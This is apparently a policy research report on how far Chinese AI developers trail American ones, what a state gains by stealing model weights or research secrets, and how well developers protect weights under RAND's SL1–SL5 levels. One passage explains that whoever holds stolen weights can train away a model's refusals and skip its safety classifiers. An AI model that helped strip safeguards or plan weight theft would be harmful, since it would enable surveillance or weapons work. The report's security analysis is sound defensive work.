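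Russia has the fewest options. It has its own AI developers, mainly Sberbank and Yandex, but Western countries have banned sales of advanced chips to it since 2022. In early 2025, President Putin instructed his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

### Who could reach the frontier unaided

China is the only country besides the United States with a realistic chance of reaching the frontier on its own within a few years, and even China would rely partly on imported, smuggled or rented chips. South Korea and France could train strong models, but only with Nvidia chips. Other countries would need far more computing power than they have announced.

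Most governments will therefore buy access to a frontier model, and the US government can take it away. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide because it couldn't check its users' nationalities. The US government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations. An alliance with the United States may bring chips and early access, though the June order made no exception for allies.

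Open release is the more dependable route as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. While they do, stealing an American model would save a state such as Russia only the time until the next Chinese release. If Beijing used its new licensing powers to stop the releases, theft would save much more time.

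## Forecasting when China will reach a given capability

The simplest way to forecast when Chinese developers will match a given model is to extend the trend in their models' scores until it reaches that model's score. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected outsiders on 7 April 2026, is a useful test case. Its estimated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is 161.

### Extending the trend to one model

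In July 2026 scaling01 fitted a line through the scores of the leading Chinese models and extended it to 161. The line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, which gives a catch-up time of 11 months from Mythos Preview's release. The 90 per cent band runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, or roughly nine to 14 months after the release.

Epoch AI's scores of 1 September give almost the same date. From DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, 12 Chinese models set a new national record. A straight line through them rises 10.7 points a year and stood at 154.2 when K3 came out:

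time to target = (161 − 154.2) / 10.7 = 0.64 years, or about seven and a half months

Counting from K3's announcement on 16 July, the line reaches 161 in early March 2027.

That is much longer than K3's five-month lag, partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the American trend line, which reached 161 only in mid-May. Chinese scores have also risen more slowly than American scores, which have risen 14 points a year.

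The date depends heavily on which models go into the line.

| Basis | Chinese gain per year | Date for 161 |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, leading Chinese models | Not given | 7 March 2027 |
| scaling01, Zhipu only | 16.2 points | 31 December 2026 |
| scaling01, Moonshot only | 13.8 points | 23 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI's scores, 12 record-setting models since January 2025 | 10.7 points | Early March 2027 |
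| Epoch AI's scores, six record-setting models of 2026 | 20 points | Early October 2026 |
| K3's score plus the American rate of progress | 14 points | About 20 October 2026 |

The autumn dates are earlier because K3 scored three points above the long-run line. They are a better guide than March if K3 marked a lasting acceleration, but not if it was an unusually good model on an unchanged trend. scaling01 leans towards the unchanged trend. The clearest earlier break in the trend came with reasoning models in late 2024, and a more doubtful one came with models that carry out long tasks in late 2025. Neither was due to model size, whereas the most obvious new thing about K3 is that it is nearly twice as big as DeepSeek's V4.

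scaling01's band is also too narrow. It covers the uncertainty in the line but holds Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161, although the estimate could be anywhere from 158 to 166. The 12-model line reaches 158 in late November 2026 and 166 in late August 2027. Individual models also land above or below any trend. Epoch AI allows for this scatter when it projects the American frontier, and its 90 per cent interval for 1 January 2027 runs from 166 to 176, equal to almost nine months of progress.

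### Chinese models since July

No Chinese model had reached 161 by 1 September. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, scored 156.4, and a revised DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2. Both were slightly below K3, so at least three Chinese companies were within about two points of each other.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was available for testing by late October. Epoch AI's September data don't include it, so its score here is a projection from K3's. If Moonshot kept improving at 13.8 points a year, K3.1 Pro would score about 161, and China would have matched Mythos Preview after less than seven months.

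Other tests of the autumn models are less favourable to China. The best open-weight model on a version of the ECI for cyber security is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that it matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, at the beginning of 2026, before Mythos Preview. The measurement covers only hacking and related skills, although Tom's Hardware reported the gap as one in general intelligence. A Chinese developer could therefore match Mythos Preview's overall score well before matching its ability to break into networks.

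### Why the choice of index changes the answer

scaling01's analysis, which projects that China will catch up with Mythos Preview in March 2027, reaches opposite conclusions about whether China will overtake the United States, depending on the index used. The two countries' trend lines cross in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February, but they never cross on the ECI.

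The forecasts differ because the two indexes give different growth rates. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. On the ECI, the trend line for 12 Chinese models rises 10.7 points a year and the American line rises 14, so the gap grows by about three points a year, which adds nearly three months to the lag each year. Zhipu gained 16.2 points a year, slightly more than OpenAI's 14.3, but it started about nine points behind. At these rates, Zhipu would need almost five years to overtake OpenAI and would never overtake Anthropic, which gained 18 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included.

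Even the forecast that China will never catch up depends on the period chosen. Record-setting Chinese models from 2026 alone show a gain of 20 points a year on the ECI, and extending that trend would put China ahead in the second half of 2027. Six models over six months are too few to support such a forecast, but they are enough to make "never" look overconfident.

China gained much faster than the US on Artificial Analysis's index. scaling01 considered whether this was because American models were nearing the index's maximum score of 100, but correcting for that didn't remove the difference. Other possible explanations are distillation, the ease of following a path somebody else has found, and luck, since the comparison picks out the two Chinese companies whose scores grew fastest. The index also gave a lot of weight to well-known coding and multi-step tasks, which developers can train their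 models for.

A change to the index partly supports the last explanation. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests and raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored 58 and the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which widened the lead over open-weight models from 3 points to 12. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) concludes that the new tests removed the benefit of tuning models to public questions.

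The new index probably shows a bigger gap partly because it gives more weight to fields in which Chinese models are weak, and not just because it uses private tests. K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 per cent on a new private coding test, about the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It fell far behind in science, scoring 34 per cent on a set of research tasks where GPT-6 Astra scored 63, and 37 per cent on hard academic questions where Opus 5.5 scored 68. Yet it came first on a test of work at a computer's command line.

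The 3-point gap became 12 without any change in the models, so the index is a poor basis for a trend that spans both versions. Artificial Analysis has introduced a separate Progress Index, whose design draws on the ECI, for comparisons over time.

Other measures from 2026 conflict. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that in May the US government's testing body, CAISI, found a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady one. Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrowing gap in cyber security. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that the American lead on LiveBench fell from 15 per cent early in the year to 9 in May and 3 in October. Such percentages are a poor basis for a forecast, though extending the last two in a straight line would put China ahead by the end of December.

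### What could break the trend

A straight-line forecast depends on current conditions continuing. Several are likely to change by 2030, and the compute formula gives a rough estimate of how much each change would affect the forecast. The figures below assume that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Change | Effect on the lag | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Controls halve China's chips relative to America's | Longer | 3 months |
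| Controls cut them to a quarter | Longer | 6 months |
| Defences stop distillation | Longer | Up to 6 months |
| Chinese factories reduce the compute ratio from 16 to 5 | Shorter | 5 months |
| China alone finds a method that needs a quarter of the compute | Shorter | 6 months |
| American developers stop making progress for a time | Shorter | At most the length of the halt |

Tighter chip rules and distillation defences are already in force, so they are the most likely to matter in 2027. Tom's Hardware's estimate of a nine-month lag is consistent with defences that work only partly. Domestic chips would take longer to help China. Epoch AI thinks the odds of catching up in chip production rise over time, but its projections for Huawei suggest that a large effect is unlikely before about 2028. Even then, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has to fall, and American companies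 will be adding chips too.

A new method could widen or narrow the gap. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, then a leading non-reasoning model, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5 in the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues. They attribute this partly to OpenAI having spent the previous year making its models cheaper and faster more than smarter. But OpenAI had already found a new way to make progress, which was to build reasoning models. Its o1, released nine days before V3, scored 9.5 points higher on the ECI. Less than a month after V3, DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, reduced the difference to three points.

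The episode suggests that a leader's breakthrough can reopen a gap that looked closed, and that followers can then quickly close most of it. A Chinese breakthrough would give China a lasting advantage only if its inventors kept it secret. Secrecy is less likely at companies that publish their methods and weights.

The effect of automated AI research is harder to estimate. If AI systems do much of the work of developing new ones, a company with more chips can run more of these systems. In April, Anson Ho of Epoch AI described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and he expects that to change within a few years. He warns that the gap in capability could then widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

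Suppose a Chinese developer is 6 ECI points behind the leader and both gain 14 points a year. If the leader then doubles its pace for a year while the follower's stays the same, the gap grows to 20 points. At 14 points a year, the follower now needs 17 months to reach the leader's current level, up from five. But the backward-looking lag, meaning the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is only nine months, because the leader gained those 20 points at twice the follower's pace. Looking only at the lag would greatly underestimate how much time a stolen model could save.

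The follower may speed up too. Chinese developers also say their models are accelerating their research. If the follower in the example doubled its pace at the end of the year, it would need about nine months instead of 17. The effect therefore depends on how much of the acceleration comes from computing power, which American companies have more of, and how much comes from methods that spread to other developers.

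### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

American companies withheld several of their best models in 2026 and paused some training. Withholding a model and pausing training affect the gap with China differently.

When the leader withholds a model, the public gap looks smaller than the real one. When K3 appeared in July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were withholding them because the legal position on releasing such models was uncertain. Epoch AI's scores fit this suspicion. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no American model on general release had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend line had reached 165. The shortfall equals more than two months of American progress. This evidence isn't conclusive, because American companies had gone even longer without a new record between December 2024 and March 2025, when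 nobody blamed withheld models.

The apparent narrowing didn't last. K3 soon fell in Artificial Analysis's index, and by late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Withholding a model may lengthen the catch-up time by preventing others from distilling it.

A pause in training delays the next American model, so it can shorten the real gap, but only slightly unless the pause is long. If every American company stopped frontier training for a month and Chinese developers continued to gain 14 points a year, the gap would shrink by about one point. That change would be too small to detect reliably on the ECI, since the uncertainty in K3's score is about two and a half points in either direction. Most pauses would shorten the gap by less, because a company that stops one training run can still do other research, and Chinese developers who rely on American models for data would also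 slow down. There is no good evidence that the pauses of 2026 measurably shortened the gap.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took K3 as proof that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. He didn't estimate how many months of delay regulation would cause. A small gap between the US and China also strengthens the case for a policy he already favours.

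### What forecasters expect

Few public statements about the gap contain both a number and a date, and many come from people with something to gain.

Ho's April forecast is among the more useful. He thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. He is much less certain about what happens after that. He reasons that the compute gap has changed little so far, which would explain why the capability gap hasn't changed much either, but he calls this a weak guess because nobody has good data on the companies' total computing budgets. Epoch AI doesn't sell frontier models, so it has less at stake than the developers.

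Executives in China have mostly been cautious. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be widening, and Justin Lin, then at Alibaba, gave Chinese companies little chance of overtaking soon. Both worked for companies that wanted more chips, which gave them a reason to sound pessimistic, but those companies also had models to sell, which gave them a reason not to. In November, Kai-Fu Lee put the gap at six to 12 months, but that estimate doesn't show how fast the gap will change. Lee runs a Chinese AI company and benefits if customers think Chinese models are catching up.

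The boldest claims followed K3's release. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, extrapolated from the British institute's cyber results, telling NDTV that the gap would soon disappear because what took 10 months now took four. But a follower that relies on the leader's methods and outputs can't keep reducing its lag at the same rate until none is left. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, whose LiveBench figures show the steepest narrowing, was more careful. He doubts that American supremacy is stable in the long run, but says the narrowing gap doesn't mean that Chinese companies will take the lead.

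The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* makes a testable prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American leaders on a major general leaderboard. K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, but the prediction excludes wins in a single field. In March, Alibaba's best model was 54 points behind Anthropic's on Arena's general ranking, according to Stanford HAI (2026), while the four leading American companies were within 25 points of each other. Chinese models later entered Arena's top five without taking and holding first place. In late October, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index ranked below the top five. Even a Chinese win would be weak evidence about catch-up time, since it might last only until the next American release.

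### Three cases for planning

No forecast is good enough to support a single estimate of the catch-up time, which may also be different for a model stolen in 2027 than for one stolen in 2030. Three cases cover most of the range that matters for security.

| Case | Catch-up time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-parity | Two months or less | Distillation continues, and China also gets far more chips, finds a compute-saving method that it keeps secret, or benefits from a long American halt |
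| Steady lag | Six to nine months | The chip ratio and both countries' rates of progress stay about the same, and defences reduce distillation without ending it |
| Widening lag | Eighteen months or more | Distillation largely stops and China's relative chip supply falls to a quarter, or automated research speeds up American developers much more than Chinese ones |

The steady case has the most historical support. The seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025 falls within it, and the lag never reached either extreme in those years. The March 2027 forecast for Mythos Preview falls between the steady and widening cases. The earliest dates, in October 2026, are at the short end of the steady case.

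To reach near-parity, China would need to cut its mid-2026 lag by three to six months. Domestic chips could provide most of that reduction, but probably not before 2028. A secret method or a long halt in American AI development could close the gap sooner, and a national project that pooled half of China's chips might provide a one-time gain of two to seven months. The gap could widen before China has a chance to reach near-parity, because American companies are already adding chips faster and limits on rented chips and distillation are in place. If China started five to eight months behind and lost both distillation and three-quarters of its chip supply relative to that of the United States, it would end up 17 to 20 months behind.

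For models that American companies finish in 2027, the steady case is therefore the best starting point, and a widening lag is more likely than near-parity. The forecast is much less reliable for 2029 or 2030, when Chinese chip production and automated research could push the gap in opposite directions.

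## What a thief gains from weights and from research secrets

Stealing an American model helps China only if it can use what it steals, whether it would otherwise need six months or 18 to match that model. China could use stolen weights almost at once, but stolen research secrets would help only with later models.

### Uses of a stolen model

According to RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the model's structure before training begins. It is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights file. The developer has no control over a stolen copy. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off worldwide, but a stolen copy would have kept running.

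The thief can also remove the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only adjusts the weights, so a thief who has them can undo it with further training. Many developers also use separate programs to check requests and answers, which a thief would not run. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses of a model without safeguards. The post is a list of motives that Banerjee calls hastily written, so it is more useful for its reasoning than as evidence of what states intend.

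Distillation also works better with the weights. A thief who has them can see all of the model's reasoning, which public services usually hide, and the probability the model gave to every possible next token. These probabilities can show that the model almost chose a different answer, which the text alone doesn't reveal. The developer can't charge the thief for messages or close their account. The thief could also skip distillation and train the stolen model further on their own data, such as military documents.

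Selling the model looks less promising. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it has far fewer chips. Selling access publicly could also expose the theft, because a developer can train its model to respond distinctively to a secret phrase and then try that phrase on any service it suspects. The thief could instead sell the weights privately to another government. Banerjee suggests a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

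### The chips needed to run it

American companies don't publish the size of their best models, so suppose the stolen one has 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than Kimi K3, and fills 3 terabytes. The chips also need memory for the text that the model is working on, and allowing a third more for this brings the total to 4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so:

chips for one copy = 4,000 GB / 80 GB = 50

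Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number, usually with some loss of quality.

| Chip | Memory | Chips per copy, one byte per parameter | Chips per copy, half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 50 | 25 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 28 | 14 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 14 | 7 |

One copy can work on many tasks at once. Each time the chips read through the weights, they produce one token for every task. An H100 can read its whole memory about 40 times a second, so each task gets at most about 40 tokens a second. If a long programming or hacking task takes 2 to 10 gigabytes of memory, the spare terabyte has room for 100 to 500 of them.

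The next table uses these assumptions and compares the result with China's computing power at the end of 2025, which was at most 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

| Tasks at once | Copies of the model | H100s | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 to 100 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.05 to 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 200 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 | 0.5 to 3% |
| 1 million | 2,000 to 10,000 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 5 to 26% |

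China could therefore run a stolen model on a large enough scale to matter for espionage or weapons research without slowing its own companies much. Offering the model to the whole economy would require chips that are already running Chinese models.

A state with fewer chips could also make heavy use of stolen weights. If India's 38,000 chips all had as much memory as an H100, they could hold 760 copies of the model, which could work on at least 76,000 tasks at once. Russia can't legally buy advanced Western chips, but 1,000 smuggled H100s would hold 20 copies, enough for 2,000 to 10,000 tasks at once. That would support a large hacking operation, but not a service for the country's businesses.

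These figures are all rough. If the stolen model were three times as large, it would need about three times as many chips. The thief would also have to write software to run the model on its own hardware, which is harder if the developer uses a different kind of chip, as Google does for Gemini. Neither problem would stop China for long, since its companies already run models of nearly 3 trillion parameters. A state with very few chips could distil the stolen model into one small enough for a single H100, though the smaller model would be somewhat less capable, as in DeepSeek's experiment.

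Speeding up AI research takes more chips, because somebody has to run the experiments that the model suggests. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, and a stolen model makes the other half of the work go five times as fast:

new time = 0.5 + 0.5 / 5 = 0.6 of the old time

The research would go about 1.7 times as fast, rather than five times. A laboratory with fewer chips than the model's American owner spends more of its time waiting for experiments to run, so it would gain less from the same model.

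### Models that aren't on sale

A government can already use most American models that are on sale, if necessary through accounts under false names, as the distillers did. Stealing one would also let the government use the model privately, see all of its reasoning and remove its safeguards. If a company uses a model only internally, stealing it would also give the government all of the model's abilities, which it has no other way to get.

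The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real risk to American interests comes from internal models, including products still in testing and specialised models that help develop new AI. It says Chinese developers could distil these into smaller, cheaper models and so get around the export controls. That is right about running the models, but distillation would not give China the chips to keep up with the next American model.

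Banerjee also thinks unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing, but mainly if they make AI research much faster, and is unsure about those that don't. That condition seems too strict. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before any outside customer did, and the model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Even if it had been useless for AI research, a hostile state would have had a reason to steal it, because the state could have used those weeks to attack networks before their owners had a comparable model to help find and fix the flaws.

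Tighter controls on access blur the difference between released and unreleased models. In July 2026 only selected American organisations could use Mythos, so for everyone else it was much like an internal model. In the autumn, even models on general sale became harder to distil. A thief gains more from stealing the weights when these controls work better.

### What the file leaves out

A thief who takes only the weights doesn't get the training data, the training code, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or the results of failed experiments. Knowing which ideas didn't work could save a company short of chips a great deal of computing.

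A thief can learn some of a company's methods from the weights. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the company trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the research secrets.

Weights also become outdated quickly. Anyone who stole OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex when it came out in February 2026 would have been well ahead of every Chinese model, but by July the open-weight Kimi K3 had a slightly higher ECI score. The thief could still have used GPT-5.3 Codex, but would have had to steal again or do its own research to stay ahead.

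### Research secrets

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls research secrets "algorithmic insights" and defines them as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during the main training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after the main training, or make the finished model run faster or answer better. The definition excludes raw data, chips, the weights themselves and anything already public.

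One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. A thief who stole this method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

The compute formula gives a rough idea of what such methods are worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates of threefold yearly gains from better methods and fivefold growth in training compute, or 15-fold growth in effective compute. If a thief learned a whole year's worth of new methods at once, it could get three times as much from its chips:

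time gained = log(3) / log(15) = 0.41 years, or about five months

The thief would keep this advantage in each new model until its own researchers would have found the methods themselves. The estimate assumes that the methods work equally well on the thief's chips and data, which may not be true.

A stolen method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. China has all three, though not enough chips. A state that can't train a large model would gain much more from stealing weights than methods, although it could sell a stolen method to a better-equipped country or use it to improve an open-weight model.

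Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few well-protected servers and watch for anyone copying terabytes of data. But copies of a training method exist in researchers' code, messages and memories, and a spy needs only one. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of the company's designs, according to The Cipher Brief, and a year later a former Google employee faced charges of stealing AI trade secrets.

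The most valuable ideas can be simple. Modern language models depend on attention, which lets a model weigh how much each word in a text matters to the others. Experts at a RAND workshop said an insight this simple could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The 20 participants rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Companies can limit how many employees know each secret, but researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams.

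Some secrets don't last long because releasing a model can reveal them, as o1 did with reasoning models. But a method for preparing training data could stay secret for years because customers never see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model, though they don't estimate the value of particular insights. Their view is most convincing for a country like China, which trains its own large models, and for methods that nobody can infer from the finished product.

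### The comparison with Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union stole research secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), the most valuable information passed to the Soviet Union came from Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos. The simplest kind of bomb fires one piece of uranium into another down a tube. Plutonium was easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium, but Fuchs and Hall revealed that it would go off too early in this design. A plutonium bomb had to compress the metal from all sides instead, as the first Soviet bomb did.

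Historians give only vague estimates of how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, believed that they cut months or even years from it, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He said in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the Soviets could have managed without the intelligence, but more slowly. The historian Michael Gordin, speaking at the Carnegie Council (2010), thought they would probably have needed "not much longer". Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives a more definite one to two years, which is probably too precise. Wellerstein (*Why spy?*, 2015) thinks the saving is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists also redid all the work independently.

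They did so because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the programme for Stalin, feared that the documents might be a trap. He let very few people see the stolen information and had several laboratories check it. Most Soviet physicists learned only in the late 1980s how much had come from spies. Much of the other information they needed was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, which described the kinds of plants a country would need and the order in which the work had to be done.

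American forecasts don't show how much time spying saved the Soviet Union either. One pointed to 1951, two years after the first Soviet test, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, but not all of that gap can be credited to the spies, because forecasters also had to guess how good Soviet engineers were and how much uranium the country could find.

Uranium was the Soviet programme's main bottleneck. In August 1945 Soviet leaders didn't know where they would get enough. According to Gordin, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had secured 97 per cent of the world's known deposits. The Soviets found large deposits in East Germany in 1946, and by 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in a German town had saved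 a year in building the first experimental reactor. He had promised a bomb for 1947, but problems with producing plutonium helped to delay it until 1949. Getting the design a year early doesn't bring the test forward by a year if the plutonium isn't ready, which supports Gordin's view that the spies saved relatively little time.

Stolen AI research secrets would help China in much the same way. They would spare its developers some experiments, but wouldn't provide the chips to train the next model. Beijing might also face Beria's dilemma, because sharing stolen methods with Alibaba, DeepSeek and their rivals would increase both the benefit and the risk that the theft became known.

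Stealing a model's weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb than to getting the design that Fuchs gave the Soviets. The Soviets still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium, but someone who steals weights gets the product of all the computing power used to train the model. The thief can also make as many copies as its chips can run, and can test them within days, while the Soviets had to blow up their only bomb to be sure it worked. But a four-year-old AI model would be almost worthless, while the bomb design of 1945 was still valuable in 1949.

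Gordin argues that controlling uranium is the way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, because secrets always get out. Chip export controls apply the same reasoning to AI, and they limit what China could achieve with stolen methods. They do much less to limit the use of stolen weights, because a few thousand chips can run a model on thousands of tasks at once, and China has hundreds of times as many chips.

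## How well the weights are protected and how long better protection takes

China's chip shortage does little to protect American developers once their weights are stolen, so developers have to prevent the theft. The leading companies can probably stop most criminals from stealing weights, but not a determined state, and protection against the most capable states is unlikely before 2028.

### Five levels of security

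RAND rates a developer's protection on a scale from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop. The table gives the largest operation each level should withstand, using the definitions Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat, and the number of independent layers of defence RAND asks for.

| Level | Attackers | Largest operation | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
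| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | 8 |

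SL5 is meant to stop attackers with 1,000 times the budget of those SL3 is meant to stop. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A company therefore needs SL4 to resist routine Chinese espionage, and SL5 if its model is one of Beijing's few top targets.

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting the weights, keeping them on servers instead of laptops and requiring more than a password to log in. At SL3 the company must also assume that an attacker may be an employee. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and they can use the model only through software that makes copying them difficult.

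At SL4 the company moves its most important defences from software to hardware. It uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and special chips to keep the weights encrypted except during computation, a technique called confidential computing. SL5 adds a completely isolated network and security equivalent to that required by the American government for its most sensitive intelligence.

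Multiple layers of protection matter because any one can fail. If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, two layers would let through one in four, and eight would let through one in 256. Real layers are less independent, since one corrupt administrator may get past several at once.

Experts agree much less about the upper security levels than the lower ones. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

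### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

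Anthropic's own statements support much of this. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it didn't think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is better evidence that Anthropic is below SL4 than the anonymous sources are. It is less clear whether Anthropic meets SL3, which should stop disloyal employees, because "sophisticated insiders" could mean ordinary employees with a lot of access or agents backed by a foreign government, whom the higher levels are meant to stop. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting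 its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

In their voluntary safety policies, the developers also promise stronger security for more capable models. RAND reviewed such policies in 2024 and found that they did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures. Anthropic's August admission suggests that capabilities have since grown faster than protection.

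Progress towards SL3 has been slow. In May 2024, RAND (2024) listed the measures that developers should adopt first, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and having outside experts test the defences. Few companies had adopted these measures widely, but RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, the two companies were still at or just below SL3, although SL3 also requires measures that were not on the list.

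RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 specific controls, which a developer should be able to introduce within six to 12 months. A company that began when RAND published them in August would finish between February and August 2027. It would then have good protection against criminals and insiders, but not against China. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional committee that the United States couldn't safeguard its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

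### What SL5 would require

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has been working out how developers could. About 100 engineers and security specialists take part in its technical work. The group published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though this doesn't commit either company to following the standard.

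Under the draft, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network not connected to the internet. Inside this network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few programs that need direct access to them. The developer must test and digitally sign every program before it can run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the isolated network.

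A physical limit on outgoing data gives the enclave a last line of defence if everything else fails. It works because the weights are so much larger than the text a model produces:

time to copy the weights = size of the file / maximum outgoing rate

The next table applies this to 3 terabytes of weights, using illustrative limits. The last column assumes that a token is about four bytes and that each task produces 40 tokens a second.

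| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 3 terabytes | Text tasks the enclave could still serve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 3.5 days | 62,500 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 35 days | 6,250 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 11 months | 625 |

At the strictest limit, the company could still run hundreds of tasks at once, but a thief would need most of a year to copy the file and would have to use the entire connection throughout, which monitors should notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

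The limit causes the most difficulty for training one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The draft requires each enclave to fit in a single facility, and transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across sites infeasible. Smaller transfers between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. The draft leaves open whether even this could keep out a leading state. That question became more pressing on 2 December, when the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. The second device would add little protection if both relied on a method that AI could break.

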